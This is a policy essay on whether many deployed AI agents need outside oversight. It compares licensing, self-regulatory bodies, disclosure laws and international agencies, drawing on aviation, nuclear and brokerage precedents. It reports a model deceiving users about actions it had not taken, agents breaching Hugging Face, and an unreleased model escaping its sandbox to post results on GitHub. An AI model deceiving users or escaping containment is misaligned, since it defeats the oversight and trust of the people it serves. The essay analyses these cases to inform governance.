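# Whether governing many deployed advanced AI systems requires external institutions

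## The question, its terms and the scale of deployment

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company practices through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, that most papers on AI's gravest risks had focused on a single advanced system going wrong.

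By the end of 2026, a great many advanced AI systems were in use at once, built by competing companies in several countries. Some people conclude that these companies cannot keep such a world safe on their own, however sincere their efforts, and that outside institutions must set rules for AI or check it, as they came to do for nuclear technology. Whether they are right depends on a few terms that people often use loosely.

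### One refund and the terms it needs

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, describes an assistant called a dot. In one example, the dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

The dot runs on a *model*, a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer produces the weights by training the model on data, and they stay the same for every user until the developer changes them. OpenAI's executives said at the September launch that dots would use a model named GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). It was a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task.

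When a model looks up the price of a television for a household, the copy running for that household is called an *instance*. Another instance may be rearranging shifts at a volunteer event for the household next door, and thousands of instances can share the same weights.

The dot is an *agent* because it has tools, such as access to its owner's apps, and can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its owner approves the refund request but not the searching and reading that lead up to it. An instance that only explained how price matching works would be a chatbot. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover agents, defines them in much the same way.

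The *deployed system* is the model in use, together with its tools and permissions. Permissions matter because a dot that can move money carries quite different risks from one that can only read shop websites, even if both run on identical weights. Use inside the developer also counts as deployment, although figures for customers leave out agents used this way. The evaluation group METR spent a month of early 2026 assessing the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

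*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing goals, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A dot that sends the refund request without waiting for approval is misaligned, and so is one that tells the shop about a rival's offer that does not exist. A dot that misreads the price-match policy has made a mistake, and an owner who has it submit a forged receipt is misusing it. These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice, but one recent case of misalignment is fairly clear. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A dot running on it might have claimed to have sent a refund request when it had not. Agents with more access can do more harm, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging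 Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### The argument in premises

The case for outside institutions has three premises:

1. The more advanced AI systems act in the world, the greater the chance that at least one of them causes a serious misalignment failure.
2. No developer's restraint binds the other developers.
3. Only a body outside the developers can close the gap that this leaves.

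If all three are true, governing many deployed AI systems requires *external institutions*, meaning public or private bodies, outside the developers, that set or check rules for them.

The reasoning behind Premise 1 is that if each system has a small chance of serious failure, more systems mean a greater chance that at least one fails. How fast that chance grows depends heavily on whether the systems fail independently, and the premise doesn't establish whether they do.

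Premise 2 is partly true by definition. *Voluntary restraint* covers the safety measures, delays and limits that a developer adopts without being legally required to, so one company's restraint does not bind its rivals. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept one deceptive model from its own customers, but any competitor remained free to release a model that was deceptive in the same way. Developers may still follow one another out of concern for their reputation or their customers, and evidence can test whether they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to encourage this by grading companies in public, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the grades as a counterweight to competitive pressure. The early signs are not encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding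 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, especially the word "only". The premise makes two claims, that nothing else would close the gap and that an outside body would. A person could accept that risk rises with the number of systems and that restraint does not spread, and still think that lawsuits and existing law are enough. Someone else could agree that something is missing but doubt that any outsider could test these systems well enough to provide it. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the risk is large enough to justify an institution's expense and other drawbacks, including delays to useful products.

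### Copies, models and developers

"Number" in this argument can mean running copies of one model, distinct models, or independent developers. These counts differ by many orders of magnitude, and each premise depends on a different one.

The case for Premise 1 rests mostly on copies, because individual instances send the emails and move the money. User figures give a rough idea of how many instances there might be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February 2026. Later figures are higher. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI alone had passed that number by the end of July. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*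 (2026) reported that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December, of whom more than 100 million paid. Use is uneven, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population within three years, while Bengio and colleagues thought it was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Most of those users are chatting, and counts of agents are harder to find. The best recent figure comes from Microsoft (2026), which reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its console for tracking them, between May and mid-November 2026. This figure could overstate or understate the number of agents running. A registered agent may sit idle for months, but it may also run as many instances at once, and the register does not cover agents that households use or that employees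 set up without telling anyone.

The cost of running an AI system limits how many copies can exist. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work people do), considers two extremes. If such a system were very expensive to run, only a few copies could exist and the world would hardly change at first. If it were cheap, there might be hundreds of millions. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be rather like doubling the US workforce.

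Copies of one model share its weights and therefore its defects, so a flaw that makes one copy send unapproved refund requests is probably present in all of them. For this reason, 50 million agents should not be treated as 50 million separate draws in the lottery. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one shared defect or event makes many units fail at once. Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A large number of copies may therefore add less to the chance of some failure than the lottery comparison implies, and more to the damage when a failure occurs.

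Counting distinct models gives a far smaller figure, and one developer may account for several. OpenAI produced GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra within a short time of each other and judged only one of them fit for its customers. Training can go wrong with each new model. The number of products is a poor guide to the number of models, because several products can run on the same model. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 leading agents and describes documentation in the field as inconsistent.

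This number matters most for premise 3. No agency could examine 50 million agents individually, but one could conceivably test a few dozen models before release. Such testing would catch only the dangers already present in a model, however. Critch and Russell argue that some harm comes from interactions between different companies' systems, with nobody in particular responsible, and that auditing individual companies will not prevent it. If they are right, an outside body would have to monitor deployed systems, which is a much bigger job.

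Premise 2 concerns developers. With a single developer in the world there would be no rivals for its restraint to bind, however many copies it ran. How many there are depends on where one draws the line:

- five, in the estimates of computing capacity that the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)), which cover only some of the top developers;
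- nine, in the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026: Anthropic, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai;
- twelve, if the test is having published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and reduce catastrophic risks, as counted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

With only a dozen firms, agreement might be easier than the word "many" suggests. But the nine in the index belong to companies based in the United States, China and France, so no national regulator has all of these companies on its territory.

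### From a duty to report to an international agency

"External institution" covers a wide range of bodies, and people who say they oppose regulation may be perfectly happy with some of them.

A disclosure duty is at the weak end, since it only obliges developers to report certain facts. If dots began to send refund requests without approval, OpenAI would have to report it but could keep selling them. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the American rules for cyber incidents. The US government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered work on incident reporting at its first meeting in October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

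An outside auditor goes further, by examining the models or the company's practices and giving a verdict. In the refund case, an auditor would test the dot on many purchases to see whether it always waited for permission. METR's assessment is a small example, and it depended on the four companies taking part. Audits have force when another party requires them, and that party need not be the state. Trout and colleagues note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and they want insurers to consider audits when covering AI agents. Under the definition above, an insurer that requires an audit is an external institution.

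A *self-regulatory organisation* is a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members, usually overseen by a public agency. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could fine OpenAI for the unapproved refund requests, under rules that OpenAI and its competitors helped write.

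*Licensing* requires a regulator's permission before an activity may start or continue. Under a licensing agency, the first dot could not have gone on sale until officials were satisfied with it. Critch and Russell cite the US Food and Drug Administration's testing of food and drugs as a precedent for algorithms. The US government has already intervened before a release, though case by case. At its request, OpenAI first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could have its capabilities assessed, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Anthropic had earlier received a directive to restrict access to two of its models.

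An international agency comes last in the range because it would work across borders. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting and inspections, called *safeguards*, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA does not license reactors, so in that respect its powers are weaker than a national regulator's. A world AI agency on the same pattern might be able to inspect OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but have no power to stop any of them.

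Most of what existed in 2026 was near or below the bottom of this range. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some company practices legally required.

### Why nuclear technology comes up, and four answers

People compare governing AI to governing nuclear power because the problem looks similar and governments have already dealt with the nuclear version. An accident at one power station could harm people who had never dealt with its operator, and careful operators could not make the others take care. Governments eventually created national licensing bodies and an international agency. Leading AI scientists and executives have also compared AI to nuclear risk. In 2023 they signed a statement, quoted by Critch and Russell, that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such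 as pandemics and nuclear war". That statement is about how bad the outcome could be and does not mention institutions. It also refers to nuclear war, whereas reactor licensing was developed for nuclear power. AI differs physically from nuclear power too, since a reactor takes years to build and stays where it is, while a developer with spare computers can start a thousand more instances of an AI system in an afternoon.

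Opinion divides roughly four ways. Some hold that a public regulator must be able to block AI systems, because a regulator that can only monitor them leaves the decision with the developer. Others think developers can regulate themselves if a public agency supervises them and can step in. A third group thinks only an international agency would be enough, because developers are in different countries and their models cross borders. A fourth sees no need for a new institution, believing that courts, existing regulators and commercial pressure can handle AI as they have handled other risky products.

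## The view that a public regulator must be able to block AI systems

People who want a regulator with the power to block AI systems argue that a company that releases a risky model keeps the revenue if all goes well, but a serious failure could hurt millions of people who never bought anything from it. Its managers therefore have reason to accept more risk than the public would. Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Only a state can put every company in its market under the same rule. On this view, the regulator must also be able to block a release, because otherwise the people who profit from it would still decide whether it goes ahead.

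Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this view in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper by 25 researchers that first circulated in 2023. They feared that companies, militaries and governments would cut corners on safety to get ahead, "leaving society to deal with the consequences". They noted that governments already oversee medicines, finance and nuclear energy, and argued that AI needed national institutions with the expertise and authority to act quickly.

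Bengio and colleagues' most important proposal would put the burden of proof on developers. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so if officials had to prove danger before they could act, a system could be released because tests had missed its hazards. Developers would instead have to write *safety cases*, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Regulators would set the limits, have experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it. The strictest rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and would relax if progress slowed, so people who disagreed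 about the speed of progress could still agree on the policy.

### Amodei's turn from transparency to a veto

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to support binding rules more slowly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead backed transparency laws, hoping that published tests and incident reports would help later legislators decide what to regulate. By June 2026 Amodei thought these had provided enough evidence for binding rules. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had convinced him that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow.

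Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo mandatory outside testing, and the government could block or reverse a release if the model posed unacceptable risks. He chose aviation because aircraft are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day look more like weaponisable nuclear material and need tougher rules, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

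He went further in the autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned in September that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed at the end of November with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, summarises them:

- a risk assessment each time a frontier model starts training or goes into use inside the company, as well as at release;
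- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training;
- outside evaluators working inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do;
- a waiting period before a significantly stronger model may help to build the next one;
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

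The second principle goes further than the FAA comparison suggests. In June, Amodei wanted officials to have power over deployment, which would apply once a developer had a finished model to sell. Power over training would let them act while the model was still being made, before the developer used it internally. The FAA-style agency in the first essay could have done little about an agent that was never released.

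Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days. The gap is understandable because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Still, the difference between 14 days and 90 gives some idea of how much more caution a chief executive will accept when rivals must accept it too. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

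### Sunstein's commission and a nuclear comparison

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House and has no AI company to protect, reaches a similar conclusion. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, a list of sixteen design notes that he called preliminary and tentative, Sunstein (2026) argued that the United States should have an AI Regulatory Commission, just as it has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission would have five members. It could investigate companies, demand reports from them, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably with review by the courts. Sunstein wrote that it "might" have the central power, to license AI, but that this was not clear.

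He is more worried about who would control it. He would prefer the commission to be independent of the president, to reduce political pressure, but the Supreme Court has recently ruled out most independent agencies. As a fallback, he proposes that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though he admits that no court could enforce this.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also made the nuclear comparison. He resigned in early October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quoted his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported his argument that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this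 method stops working once a single mistake can lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

Chen's headline goes a little further than the words either journalist quotes. Robinson describes how a company ought to run itself, and a company could in theory adopt backups and slow planning without a regulator. His experience supports a veto indirectly. He describes his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning, and thinks they fall short because the company rushes from one launch to the next. If he is right, hiring more conscientious people would not solve the problem.

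### How one model would pass through the regime

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI scrapped in September, is a useful test case. Suppose OpenAI had decided to release it even though it tended to deceive users, and the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, alongside Amodei's essay, had been law.

The framework covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would cover OpenAI but exempt a university laboratory.

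OpenAI would next have to assess the model's risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. It would publish a summary in a *system card*, a document that describes a model's abilities and how the developer tested them. Every six months it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any substantially riskier ones used only internally.

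Then an outside evaluator with no financial stake in OpenAI would read the unredacted report, try out the company's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Developers might choose a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign those with good ratings to developers at random.

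The framework is less definite about when and how an agency could intervene, and offers legislators several options. Under the main one, an agency could act if OpenAI had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could fine OpenAI or forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

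The agency might well have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra to be deployed. Falsely telling a customer that a refund request has been submitted is a serious defect, but not a catastrophe. The evaluator could argue that a model that deceives its users may also deceive the people trying to control it, and the agency's case for blocking the model would depend on that argument. A regulator with this remit would guard against the worst failures and leave most everyday misalignment to the developer or the courts.

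If the agency objected, OpenAI could go to a judge through a fast-track procedure. Under one option, the agency could not impose anything itself and would have to sue, although it could obtain a temporary order if catastrophe was imminent. If OpenAI won and released the model, it would have 15 days to report any critical safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights or a loss of control that injured someone.

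One such decision would cover every dot that ran on GPT-6.1 Astra. But it would do little about the harm from interactions that Critch and Russell describe, because each model could pass its own test.

Anthropic's 2026 framework is also weaker than the FAA, the agency it is modeled on. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, however long that takes. Under the framework, a developer could release its model unless the agency found a violation, and the evaluator's review, which covers the six-monthly report, might not appear until months later. The safety cases of 2023 are closer to aviation in this respect.

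### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest law in force to this regime. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

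California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly require large developers to disclose information.

| | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No prior approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
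| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No prior approval |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No prior approval |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Publish tests and risk reports, engage an outside evaluator | 15 days | Rises with global revenue | Several options, from fines to restricting a model in use |

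Europe already has a public body that can take a frontier model off the market, but only after its release. The American laws give officials information and let the developer decide whether to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework that shares its title with Amodei's essay, California and New York already require the published tests, safety frameworks and system cards. The framework's regular risk reports and independent evaluators would be new.

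How much SB 53 achieves depends on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices here will affect AI governance well beyond the state. But the maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company the size of Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

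### Two interventions without a rulebook

The US government blocked two frontier models in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to comply. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

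The government never published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces it to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about selling chips to China but had never written one so broad. Anthropic attributed the order to reports that users could bypass the models' safety controls, and maintained that the flaws were minor and common to other companies' models. Some people suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out, because the two had already fallen out over military uses of its models.

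The second intervention was gentler and led to the staged release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks and reports that officials privately admitted a wholly hands-off approach could not last.

Supporters of a regulator can draw a strong argument from the June order. If a government will block a model when it is alarmed enough, then without an AI regulator it will still veto models, but in secret and under a statute written for something else. Just Security makes the related point that without broader safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off orders to use. Anthropic itself asked for a power to block unsafe models under a clear and transparent statute, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Security researchers who signed an open letter against the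 order took a similar position. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from one group that helped to draft the letter, accepts that states may regulate their companies but objects to how the US did so in this case.

Opponents can cite the same episode, in which an administration used a veto against a company it was in dispute with. A new agency would give later administrations a permanent veto. Anthropic's framework is meant to reduce this risk by limiting the agency to listed violations and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. Those limits would help only if courts enforced them quickly, since eighteen days off the market is a long time for a frontier model.

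### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace improvised oversight. The White House could get up to 30 days of early access to new models, but only from companies that agreed, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. The article lists several proposals that were before Congress in September, including an AI Guardrails Act, a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. A Senate bill for mandatory safety reviews stalled on 29 September.

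On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the main bill already there. The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had listed court enforcement among its options in June, so the bill did not reverse its position, but it was close to the weakest version of a veto that the company had described in public.

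The leaked bill would also have overridden, or *preempted*, some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was imprecisely worded. Preemption matters a good deal to the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a June blueprint from another frontier developer that would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding to them. If Congress did that, a disclosure regime could become the most that any American government was allowed to demand. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that by the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

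### Would the largest companies write the rules?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of Amodei's plan worry about it because the companies asking for regulation are the ones that could most easily comply. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. The leading companies' favourable view of some kind of oversight, including Demis Hassabis's plan at Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body, adds to the suspicion. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received elsewhere.

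The usual reply is that the rules would not apply to small companies. Anthropic's thresholds exclude any developer that neither earns $500 million a year from AI nor spends $1 billion on research, and Bengio and colleagues wanted to protect small, predictable models and academic work from needless bureaucracy. This answers the worry about start-ups that build products on other companies' models. It is a weaker answer for a start-up that hopes to overtake Anthropic, which would become subject to all the rules just as it became a serious competitor. That is a real drawback, though it may be justified, since a reckless newcomer at the frontier could do as much harm as a reckless incumbent.

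The motives of the people proposing a policy are also weak evidence of whether it is sound. Sunstein had no company to protect and reached a similar conclusion, as did the academics of 2023. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, rejects reliance on the industry in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. The leaked bill suggests a more practical form of the objection. Companies may sincerely want a regulator and still use their influence over the details to get a mild one, and whether the veto works depends on those details. Sunstein's notes also leave room for such influence, since they suggest that AI companies might pay for the commission.

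### The manufacturer's own engineers

Aviation is an awkward model for anyone who worries about regulatory capture, because the FAA relies heavily on the companies it oversees. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to approve work on its behalf while the companies continue to pay their salaries.

This went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, long enough to lose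 the aircraft. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

The committee's account of the period between the crashes is even more damaging to the case for a veto. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might suffer as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had full power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China and the European Union had already done so.

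An AI regulator would at first depend on developers in the same way. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", so under its framework developers would run their own tests and outsiders would review the results. Safety cases also rely on the developer's knowledge. Supporters reply that the outsiders would at least not work for the developer. Boeing's representatives were employees acting for the regulator, whereas the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would be outsiders with an employee's access. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making them wait before taking a job with a developer. These measures do more to secure evaluators' loyalty than to give them the knowledge they need. A later section discusses the separate problem of whether any outsider can test a frontier model well enough.

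Supporters can add that the veto did eventually work. Once the FAA grounded the MAX, it kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months while Boeing rewrote the software, which a voluntary scheme probably would not have achieved. But the agency had missed the fault despite spending about five years certifying the design. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an AI regulator would have to decide within weeks, and the less time it had, the more it would have to rely on the developer's claims.

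## The view that developers can regulate themselves under supervision

If a regulator would have to rely on the developers' knowledge anyway, it may make more sense to let the developers do most of the regulating and have a public agency supervise them. The United States regulates its stockbrokers this way, and in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI.

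The main argument for this view is that most of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies see what a new model does before anyone else. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI was trying out an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model off the open internet. The model had conflicting instructions, one of which was to post the result of an experiment on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, got out through them and posted the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. An agency that received only finished models would have heard about this much later, if at all.

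The case also illustrates how quickly a law can go out of date. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor an agent's behaviour over a whole task, because a model could string together steps that each looked harmless. A 2025 statute might have required developers to check every response separately, and a company could have complied and still missed the escape. Congress has had the same problem with its own proposals. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals in a House task force's report on AI, then less than two years old, had been "rendered obsolete" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

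A government can hire its own experts, but the US government has struggled to keep them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Distrust of people from the industry is understandable, but it excludes many of those who know how to do the job.

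Supporters also expect companies to adopt rules sooner if they helped write them. This fits quite well with the events of 29 September 2026, when the Senate's bill on safety reviews stalled and the leaders of six companies signed safety commitments at the White House. But the commitments carried no penalties, which makes the companies' speed less impressive.

### How stockbrokers regulate themselves

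The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association of brokers. FINRA is the only such association, so a firm that leaves it has to stop trading securities for the public.

Suppose a broker trades shares far too often in a retired teacher's account to collect commissions. FINRA has rules against this. Its staff draft such rules, usually after consulting brokers, but most take effect only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes them for comment and approves them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect firms periodically, riskier ones more often, and may find the trades in the firm's records. If they do, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend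 the broker or bar them from the industry, and in the worst cases expel the firm. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The firms pay for all this through fees.

"Self-regulation" is a slightly misleading name, since a public agency oversees every important step. A federal appeals court strengthened that oversight in November 2024, when it stopped FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A self-regulatory body for AI that wanted to keep a model off the market might likewise have to wait for an agency to agree.

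Supervision also takes time. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to decide on a proposed rule but can extend this to 240, long enough for a developer to replace the model that prompted the rule. A self-regulatory body for AI would act quickly only if its supervisor approved the general procedure once and then let it update the tests on its own.

FINRA's record is mixed at best. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted" and found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest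 in finding bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none.

These complaints suggest that fines would achieve little in AI, where the leading developers earn far more than most brokers. Exclusion from the market is the sanction that would matter, and it is also the part of FINRA's system closest to licensing. The complaints do not prove that the SEC would have done better alone.

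### Hassabis's Standards Body

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American Standards Body modelled on FINRA or a similar public-private partnership. Most of its money would probably come from the industry, because it would need enough to attract first-rate engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The plan has five steps:

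1. The body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class" and its maker is a "Frontier Lab", whatever country it comes from. Models below the thresholds are exempt.
2. The body encourages Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, guard against cyberattacks, vet key staff and pay for safety research.
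3. The labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body tests whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and may look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its maker can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

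"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model for a week would have done what Hassabis asked. Kahn's summary gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much tougher rule.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the deceptive model that OpenAI scrapped, would probably have done badly on these tests. OpenAI could still have released it at the third step, but at the fourth the result might have kept it off the American market, depending on where the body set the pass mark. Anthropic's framework might well have allowed its release, so the industry's body, in its final form, could be stricter than the public regulator Amodei proposed in June.

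But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If developers sat on the board that decided, they could delay the decision for years by asking for better tests. Yoshua Bengio, who led the 2024 consensus paper, told journalists he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers, but he wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

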